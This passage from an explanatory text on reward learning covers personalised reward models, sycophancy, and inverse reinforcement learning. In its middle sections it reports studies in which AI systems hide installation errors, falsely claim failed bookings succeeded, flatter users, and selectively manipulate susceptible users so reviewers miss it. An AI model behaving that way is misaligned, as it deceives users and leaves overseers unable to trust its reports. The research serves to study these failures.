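With no information about the user, the best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this success to the overlap between what individual users want and what makes an answer good for anyone. When given the user's criteria, the same model chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time, so the hard part is working out what a user wants.

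Past posts were a poor substitute for these criteria. Adding the posts directly to the input made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn the posts into a list of likely criteria worked better, and often made the reward models more accurate than they were with no profile.

Models designed for personalisation did no better than ordinary ones. The method of Poddar and colleagues scored between 54% and 71%, depending on the subject, the underlying language model and whether it had a user profile. A plain Bradley–Terry model without a profile scored 69% to 71% in its better version. But the method relies on a user's earlier choices, and the test has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to use a written profile instead. They also trained these models on different data from the test questions.

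A benchmark is useful to developers if reward models that score well on it also lead to better answers. To check this, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to improve the answers of a small language model, once by picking the best of 16 answers and once by reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and answer quality was 0.26 for the first method and 0.37 for the second, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor, and it beat two older ones, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, even 0.37 could easily arise by chance. The reward model ranked first on the benchmark led to the best answers, but the one ranked last led to the second best.

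The reinforcement learning runs also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes over-optimisation more likely. With one of the six reward models, the average score fell from 0.14 before training to 0.08 afterwards.

### What personalisation can get wrong

Most users will answer only a few questions, while a pooled reward model can learn from tens of thousands of comparisons. A personalised system therefore has to fill the gaps with what it has learned from people who seem similar, which can turn into stereotyping. In the two-answer example, 15% of the people who pick B once belong to the larger group and prefer A, so a system that acts on that single choice will misjudge them. The guarantee from Brodkey and colleagues covers only a group's average benefit, so a member with unusual tastes can still do badly, and small groups need more data.

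Such mistakes can be hard to correct, because people cannot choose answers they never see. Suppose the admissions chatbot wrongly infers that a student comes from a rich family and leaves out the Pell Grant. Her later choices will be between answers that don't mention it, so they give the chatbot no reason to change its estimate. Even when the estimate is right, a system that shows people only what they already like gives them little chance to discover anything else. Occasionally offering an answer that the model expects the user to reject would help with both problems, at the cost of some worse answers. (If a user tends to choose flattering answers, a personal reward model will learn that too.)

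A user's wishes can also conflict with other people's interests. Siththaranjan and colleagues examined this conflict by training reward models on human comparisons of answers, some judged by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. Training only on the harmlessness comparisons reduced this to 4%, but the resulting model was useless for judging helpfulness. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, because the standard used in each comparison was a hidden context that the model had to average over.

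Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range because it scores well by one standard and badly by the other. Ranking answers by the low end of their range (the 1st percentile) cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13% in the better of two versions. That version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both sets.

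A developer could combine the two approaches, using a personal score for matters that affect only the user and a shared, cautious score for possible harm to others. Someone would still have to decide which matters belong in which category, and users' comparisons do not determine that.

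## When a choice does not show what the person wants

A system that learns from the woman's choices on her lunch walks gives stopping for a doughnut a slightly higher score than walking past. It would give the same scores even if she had resolved every morning to give up doughnuts. Personalisation cannot correct this, because it only makes the model of her choices more accurate.

Four things can separate a choice from the goal behind it. People act on impulse. They approve of answers that please them, even when they came for help. They judge only what they can see. And a system can change what they want, so that their later choices favour whatever it has led them to like. (People who know that a system is learning from them may also choose strategically, which is a separate problem.)

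### Impulse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who refills the bowl may be giving her what she wants, or may be making it harder for her to stop. Online platforms face the same uncertainty when a user keeps scrolling.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive self that reacts to the item on the screen and a long-run self that thinks ahead. It treats the long-run self's preferences as the user's real ones. Each item has a probability p of tempting the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the long-run self decides whether to stay.

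While she is interested, each item gives the long-run self an average value of v and costs it W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, her interest continues with probability q. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing to her and still cost W, but she can leave only when an item fails to tempt her. This gives two averages:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

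The first term in each line covers the items she wants to see, and the second covers those she sees after she has had enough. She knows herself well enough to foresee the total, so if the net benefit would be negative, she stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Chance that an item tempts her, p | Chance that her interest continues, q | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
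| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A visit of ten items can thus be worth 10 to her or nothing, and a platform that records only the length of visits cannot tell which. If the platform makes its content more and more tempting, her use will climb steadily until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only how tempting its content is, the setting with the longest visits always leaves her with no net benefit. The platform in the model aims only to benefit its users, so the harm does not come from a profit motive.

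Removing all temptation would not be the best policy either, because tempting items may also be more enjoyable. Suppose q stays at 0.8 and an item's value rises with temptation as v = 2 + 0.8p. Visits get longer as p rises, but the net benefit grows only up to a point, from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, and then falls to zero at about p = 0.9.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared how people used Twitter with what they said they wanted to see. They recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking, which predicted what a user would reply to, share or linger on. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for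 each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

Overall, users rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. Its political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political content at least, time spent was a poor measure of what users said they wanted.

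Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking. They also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but about as many on the other side. Asking people what they want may therefore reduce the effect of impulse but still give them a one-sided view of politics if they ask for one.

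The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. A real platform could search for civil tweets from the other side. Even within the small pool, Milli and colleagues greatly reduced hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side, simply by breaking ties in favour of tweets that did not attack the other side. (Designers can also build temptation into the learner's human model, but that requires further assumptions.)

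### Approval

People also give high ratings to answers that flatter them or take their side. Researchers call a language model's tendency to produce such answers *sycophancy*. Unlike over-optimisation, sycophancy does not depend on errors in the reward model, because a reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would still reward flattery.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

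OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. Some concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The update combined several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

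For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on the ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. The flattering answer's weighted total overtakes the candid one's once the ratings make up more than a quarter of the weight.

OpenAI's release process did not catch the model's sycophancy. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The trial was a weak check on the training because both relied on users' immediate approval.

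The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let such problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In its first statement, reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

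### How flattering advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 language models and its effects on 2,405 people. The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements that mentioned potentially harmful actions. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

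The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, refers to percentage points. In their preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people affirmed the action in 39.1% of the advice requests. The models' rates average 87.4%, which is about 48 points higher and more than twice as often. The 49 is probably the average of the results for the three sets of material (48, 51 and 47), although the last set had no human answers for comparison.

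These percentages also leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the person had done. Such answers made up 57% to 86% of replies to the advice requests, depending on the model, and 69% of the human replies. GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the user in about 19% of all its replies, and people did so in about 12% of theirs. Measured this way, two of the 11 models affirmed users about as often as people did or less often, and the most affirming models did so in about 40% of replies.

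The experiments tested how such affirmation affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the forum had judged the writer to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

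On a seven-point scale, participants who received affirming replies rated themselves more in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined disputes and by 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.5 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

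Participants nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the affirming model more and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer who trained on their ratings would have made the model more sycophantic.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants in a pilot tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore compare flattery only with criticism, not with balanced advice, and some of the preference for the affirming model may be a dislike of being condemned. Cheng and colleagues also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so participants who came away feeling more in the right were not necessarily mistaken. All the participants lived in the United States, and people in other cultures may respond differently.

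### Limited sight

A careful person who dislikes flattery can still reward the wrong behaviour if she sees only part of what the system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that installs software and can hide error messages. The evaluator sees a log with no errors, which could mean that the installation worked or that the system hid a failure.

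Their model keeps noisy rationality but applies it to what the evaluator believes. She scores each run by its expected return, given what she has seen:

G_obs(run) = Σ B(run′ | what she sees) G(run′)

G is the true return of a run, and B is the probability the human evaluator assigns to each run that might have produced what she sees. G_obs is the return she expects given what she sees, which is the average of G over those runs, weighted by B. Standard RLHF assumes she sees everything, so it learns G_obs and trains the policy to maximise it.

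Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error 0, and a failure with a hidden error −1, because the user will lose time finding it. An evaluator who thinks a clean log means success 80% of the time scores it at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. When an installation fails, the policy can therefore raise its score from 0 to 7.8 by hiding the error. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy makes its results look better than they are.

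The problem remains even if the evaluator is suspicious. In this example, she would still prefer a clean log to a visible error if she thought a clean log meant success only 10% of the time. Collecting more of her comparisons would not help, because they would all reflect the same belief.

An evaluator who sees only part of what happened can also underrate good work. A successful installation with a clean log is worth 10 but scores only 7.8. Suppose the system could print a long log that proves its success but wastes time worth 1 unit to the user. That run would be worth 9 and score 9, so the policy learns to print the log even though the user would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if the state of the world fully determines what the evaluator sees, any policy that maximises G_obs without being truly optimal must show deceptive inflation,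 overjustification or both.

If the learner knows what the evaluator believes, it can sometimes correct for her limited view. In other cases, the comparisons still don't provide enough information to determine what she wants. For example, a learner could not tell from the score of 7.8 alone whether success is worth 10 and a hidden failure −1, or success 9.5 and a hidden failure 1. Modelling the evaluator's view improved results in small experiments by Lang and colleagues, but measuring a real person's beliefs is much harder.

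Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the users could not see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, which resembled therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits when users wanted approval for them.

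Because not all users reward such answers, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users. The model still learned to manipulate the susceptible ones, even when they made up only 2% of the population. It identified them from details in their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Such selective harm is hard to find, and even a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

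The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the test scores. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Language models simulated all the users. The researchers designed the ratings to reward bad answers in these settings and wrote clear signs of dependence or gullibility into the susceptible users' backgrounds. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such users when they exist, but they do not measure how many real users would reward manipulation or how easily a model could recognise them.

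### Influence

In another setting, Williams and colleagues' simulated users asked the model whether to try something risky. Users who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The model raised its ratings by changing what users did, but a system can also do this by changing what people want.

Most reward learning assumes that each person has one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person has preferences θ at each moment and scores actions by a reward function R_θ(s, a). The AI system's actions can change θ. A system that maximises the total score can therefore raise it by satisfying the preferences people already have or by creating new ones that are easier to satisfy.

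Suppose a listener values a month of folk music at 5 and a month of opera at 2. If a music service played her opera for a month, she would come to value opera at 9 and folk at 1. Without it, her tastes would stay the same. Whether a year of folk or a year of opera is better for her depends on which of her preferences count:

| Preferences that count | A year of folk | A year of opera |
|---|---|---|
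| Those she has each month | 60 | 101 |
| Those she has at the start | 60 | 24 |
| Those she has at the end | 60 | 108 |

If we count her preferences month by month or at the end of the year, opera scores higher. That may seem right for opera, since she has discovered something she loves, but with the same numbers both rules would also favour turning her into someone who craves videos that make her hate her neighbours.

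Counting only her initial preferences would protect her from the videos, but it would also keep her from the opera and hold her for life to the tastes she had when she signed up.

Another option is to count the preferences she would have developed without the system. This gives the system no credit for creating new tastes, but someone has to work out what those preferences would have been. It also accepts any change that would have happened anyway, even a drift into a habit she would later regret, and gives the system no credit for helping her change for the better.

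A stricter rule would allow an action only if every version of her that might result would prefer it to a safe default. The listener who has never heard opera and the one who loves it disagree about the year of opera, so the service would keep playing folk. Under this rule, a system could rarely do anything that might change a person, including teaching her something.

Designers can also limit how far ahead the system plans. A service that looks only one month ahead would choose folk, because 5 is more than 2, and would have no incentive to cultivate a taste for the sake of a later gain. But it could still change her tastes by accident, or through content that hooks her at once, and it would be useless for goals that take time, such as learning an instrument. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences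 change. Each either permits influence that people would not want or is too cautious.

### Whether preferences are the right target

One response to these problems is to measure preferences better, for example by asking people after they have had time to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, however well a system measures them.

One argument is that a preference leaves out the values and reasons behind it. Suppose someone prefers a blunt review of her essay to a gentle one. She may value honesty, or she may be in a hurry and want the shorter review. Her choice is the same either way, but if the honest review were the longer one, she would choose it only if she valued honesty more than saving time.

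They also argue that some values have no common scale. For example, someone may be unable to decide between a job near her family and a better-paid one abroad. If she valued them exactly equally, an extra £100 a year for the job abroad would make her choose it, but it probably wouldn't. A reward model trained on data in which she chose each job half the time would give them equal scores and predict that any improvement to one would make her prefer it.

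The theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but not good, so a cruel person's preferences can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A good adviser, for instance, tells a client when she is wrong, even if the client then gives the advice a thumbs-down. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written standard of this kind for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy in 2025 while users' ratings were rewarding it.

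Defenders of preferences can reply that in most of these cases the choice is poor evidence of what the person prefers. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state to choose. By this standard, the scroller who has had enough prefers to stop, and the evaluator would mark the installation down if she learned of the hidden error. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly treat the long-run self's preferences as the real ones.

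Defenders can also object that role standards may override people's wishes for their supposed good. And if the people affected have to agree on the standards, their preferences about them would presumably shape the outcome. Supporters of negotiated standards can answer that people in a negotiation give reasons and sometimes change their minds, which a count of their choices does not capture. Harsanyi himself excluded preferences based on sadism, envy and malice, and so relied on a moral standard that did not come from the preferences themselves.

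Influence is the hardest case for Harsanyi's view. The listener could be calm and fully informed both before and after her year of opera and still give opposite answers about whether it was worthwhile, and we could not use his test to choose between them. A role standard could require the service to tell her that it is trying to broaden her taste and to let her refuse. That would settle how the service may influence her, but not whether she is better off as an opera lover.

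## Inferring the rewards behind observed behaviour

Instead of copying a person's actions or predicting her choices, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the rewards behind them.

### The problem, and what a solution could offer

The learner starts with the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a set of demonstrations. Only the reward function is missing. In his lecture slides, Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, describes the aim as finding a reward function R for which:

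J(π_E) ≥ J(π) for every policy π

J is a policy's expected return under R, and π_E is the expert's policy. A learner with the right rewards can plan for new situations. Toussaint notes that it may even outperform the expert, since it can pursue her goal without making her mistakes.

In route-finding, a reward function can be stored in a much smaller table than a policy. Each destination is a separate task with its own best turns, so a policy table needs an entry for each combination of road segment, turn and destination. A reward table needs one only for each segment and turn, because the destination changes only where the trip ends. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for a network of 200 million segments, where the policy table would be 200 million times larger.

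### Rewards that make a policy optimal

The first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, assume that the expert acts perfectly and that the learner knows her whole policy. If the reward depends only on the state, every action in a state earns the same immediate reward, so only what comes next can make one action better than another. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition for each state s and alternative action a:

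Σ P(s′ | s, π_E(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sums run over possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the expert's expected return from s′. For example, if the expert always turns towards the café rather than the park, the café side must be worth at least as much as the park side.

Since the policy is known, V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and the conditions are linear inequalities that linear programming can solve efficiently. Many reward functions satisfy them, including one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added a criterion. They maximise the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best one across states, with a penalty for large rewards. The output is a reward for each state.

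A second algorithm handles very large state spaces by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as walking time. A third algorithm uses recorded runs instead of a complete policy.

### Matching the expert's averages

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform as well as the expert without finding her true rewards. They too assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ lists the features of a state and w their weights. The discounted feature totals that a policy produces on average are its *feature expectations*:

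μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The policy's expected return is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return whatever the weights are.

Suppose the short road to the café takes 5 minutes and the long road takes 10. Over her ten lunch walks, the woman averaged 6.5 minutes and 0.4 doughnut stops per walk. If each minute lowers her return by 1 and each doughnut raises it by 5, her average return is −6.5 + 5 × 0.4 = −4.5. If she regrets each doughnut, so that it lowers her return by 5, the average is −8.5. A policy with the same averages earns the same return as she does in both cases, but it also stops for as many doughnuts as she does even if she regrets them.

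The algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. It estimates the expert's feature expectations from the demonstrations and computes those of an arbitrary first policy.
2. It looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, t. The length of w is at most 1, so the margin cannot grow just by scaling up the weights.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, it stops.
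4. Otherwise, reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights. The new policy joins the list, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

The output is a list of policies. The designer can inspect them and choose one, or have the program pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features within ε of the expert's. With exact feature expectations, the mixture's expected return is within ε of the expert's under her true reward function, provided the absolute values of her weights add up to at most 1. With estimates from m demonstrations, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if:

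m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] ln(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features. The number of states does not appear in the bound, so a larger world does not by itself require more demonstrations. The bound is still high, at about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

In practice, Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer demonstrations. On a grid of 128 × 128 cells, their learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while three simple copying methods needed many more or never reached that level. Part of the advantage came from planning with an exact model of how the grid worked, which the copying methods did not use.

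Abbeel and Ng also tested the method in a driving simulator, with one two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles. In one style, the driver left the road on the right and came back to hit cars. In another, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the cars he ran into. The two demonstrations had the same collision average, 0.06, but the learned weight on collisions was 0.11 for the first and only 0.01 for the second. In the second case, the learned reward accounted for the crashes through a strong preference for the middle lane. A method that only copied the driver would reproduce both styles without distinguishing a driver who wants to crash from one who doesn't care. They caution that their theory guarantees the policy's performance, not the accuracy of the weights.

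### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by taking the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. It therefore favours no path for reasons that the features do not supply. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is:

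P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) lists the path's feature totals, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all paths. This is the noisy-rationality model with whole paths as the options and β = 1.

To find θ, the learner maximises the average log probability of the demonstrated paths:

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ)

The average feature totals in the demonstrations are f̃. Differentiating the first term gives f̃. For the second term:

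d ln Z / dθ = (1/Z) Σ f(path) exp(θ · f(path)) = Σ P(path) f(path)

This is the average that the model itself expects, so the gradient is:

dL/dθ = f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path)

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If the model predicts more walking than people do, the weight on walking goes down. At the maximum the two are equal, so the solution meets Abbeel and Ng's condition for performing as well as the expert.

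For the walks to the café, let the only feature be walking time in units of five minutes, which is 1 for the short road and 2 for the long one. Seven short walks and three long ones give an observed average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. At θ = 0 both roads have a probability of 0.5, so the expected average is 1.5 and the gradient is 1.3 − 1.5 = −0.2. With a step size of 1, the first update changes θ from 0 to −0.2. Further updates continue in the same way:

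| Update | θ before | Probability of short road | Expected walking time | Gradient | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.55 | 1.45 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| 3 | −0.35 | 0.59 | 1.41 | −0.11 | −0.46 |
| After many updates | −0.85 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0 | −0.85 |

Each extra five minutes therefore lowers her reward by about 0.85 units. If the short road closes and she has to choose between a 10-minute road and a new 15-minute one, the model predicts that she will take the 10-minute road 70% of the time, whereas a cloned policy has no examples of that choice to learn from.

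A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, computing for each road segment the total weight of the paths from there to the destination. An action's probability is its share of that total. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to calculate the expected visits to each segment from the starting point. These visits give the expected feature counts. When actions have random outcomes, the method is an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

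### Bayesian IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, gives a probability to every candidate reward function:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) P(R)

The designer supplies P(R), the probability of each candidate before seeing any behaviour. The probability of the demonstrations comes from a noisy choice at each state:

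P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a))

Q* is the same optimal return that defines the advantage of an action. The original algorithm samples many reward functions in proportion to their probability. Later versions look only for the most probable one, which is faster but no longer measures uncertainty.

Suppose an extra five minutes lowers the woman's reward by either 0.5 or 1.5 units, and the two values start out equally likely. At β = 1, her ten walks raise the probability of the smaller value to only 57%. A hundred walks in the same proportions would raise it to 94%. A system that keeps these probabilities can detect that ten walks are too few and ask her before it acts.

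Bayesian IRL and the maximum-entropy model assign different probabilities to paths. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Bayesian IRL's action-based rule splits the first choice evenly between the two roads, so the separate route gets a probability of one half and the other two get one quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw because the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable one.

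They compared the two rules on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, describing each route by 22 features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53.0% of test trips, compared with 50.4% for the action-based rule and 43.1% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The fastest-route model estimated travel times only from road speeds, so it was an easy baseline to beat.

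### Adversarial methods

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on Arbital, treats Abbeel and Ng's weights as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner's earlier policies. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, uses a neural network for this purpose:

1. The current policy acts in the environment.
2. The network, called the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the expert's.
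3. Reinforcement learning rewards the policy for actions that the discriminator takes for the expert's, and the cycle repeats.

No one has to choose the features by hand, although Barnes and colleagues note that training can be unstable. The output is a policy. If the policy becomes a perfect copy, the discriminator gives everything a probability of 0.5, which leaves no useful reward to use in another task.

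Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, aims to recover a reward that does carry over. As Toussaint explains, it gives the discriminator D a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)]

f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

When D equals 0.5, exp(f) equals π(a | s), so f still contains information about the expert's policy. It corresponds to the advantage of each action, which is a poor guide when circumstances change. AIRL therefore splits f into g, which should represent the reward, and h, which should represent the value of a state.

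The earlier robot loses 1 point per step and is ten steps from its goal. Ignoring noise and discounting, h is −10 at its current position, −9 one step closer and −11 one step further away. A step towards the goal gives f = −1 − 9 + 10 = 0, and a step away gives f = −1 − 11 + 10 = −2. These match the earlier advantages, but g is −1 in both cases. If someone moved the goal, the robot could use g to plan a new route, whereas following f would still take it to the old location. The split into g and h is not always correct, as Fu and colleagues' proof requires, among other things, that the reward depend only on the state and that each action have only one possible outcome in a given state.

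### The same problem in economics

Economists were already inferring rewards from sequences of decisions in the 1980s, under the name structural estimation. The classic example is John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust used records of mileage and replacements to infer the costs that would explain these decisions.

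In Rust's model, the state x is the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping the engine costs c(x) that month, which rises with mileage. A replacement costs RC and sets the mileage back to zero:

value of keeping = −c(x) + γ E[V(next mileage if he keeps it)]

value of replacing = −RC − c(0) + γ E[V(next mileage if he replaces it)]

P(replace | x) = σ(value of replacing − value of keeping)

The last line is noisy rationality for two options. Suppose Zurcher replaces 5% of engines per month at one mileage and 20% at a higher one. The value of keeping the engine exceeds the value of replacing it by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 units at the first mileage and by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 at the second. To separate present costs from future ones, Rust's algorithm starts with a guess at the costs, solves the whole maintenance problem for them, and computes the probability of Zurcher's decisions under that solution.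 It then adjusts the costs and repeats, much as the maximum-entropy method adjusts θ.

In Rust's version, the noise stands for things that Zurcher could observe but the records omit, such as a strange sound from an engine, so a decision that looks like a mistake may have been correct. IRL researchers more often describe the noise as human error, though the formula is the same. Rust used the inferred costs to predict how many engines Zurcher would replace at other prices, which a table of his past decisions could not show.

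### Route choice in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied IRL to route choice worldwide, in what they describe as the largest published real-world study of the method. They trained on 110 million trips navigated with Google Maps and tested on another 10 million. The existing baseline picked the route that minimised predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

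The baseline's suggestion matched the driver's route exactly on 42.8% of test trips, and the learned reward function raised this to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The average overlap between the suggested and actual routes rose less, from 69% to 72%, so many of the new exact matches probably replaced routes that were nearly right. The paper reports a gain of 24.1% for scooters and other two-wheelers, but its results for them cover only nine metropolitan areas.

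The form of the reward function made a large difference to driving results in those nine areas:

| How the system scores roads | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus a separate number for each road segment | 50.3% |

More than half of the total gain came from the separate values learned for individual road segments. The learned rewards transferred well between trips, because these values apply to any destination, but much less well between places. A newly opened road has no such value, and reward functions trained in one region did worse in others.

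Some of the inferred rewards correct errors in the map and are weak evidence of what drivers like. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map marked as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so training raised its reward. When the learner's model of the world is wrong, the inferred rewards compensate for the error. The higher reward for this road would mislead the system if someone later corrected the map. Many drivers were presumably also following the app's suggestions, so their trips partly reflect the old baseline.

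The choice of IRL algorithm mattered less. The best one, receding horizon inverse planning, beat the next-best by only about 0.2 percentage points. It considers all paths for the first few steps of a trip and only the best path after that. It gave the best routes when it looked ten steps ahead, and at that setting it trained 70% faster than the original maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many options nearby and approximating the rest.

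Google computes the rewards once for every segment, stores them, and runs a fast search for the best path whenever someone asks for directions. Barnes reports improvements for users in live tests but gives no figures.

### Auditing a trained model

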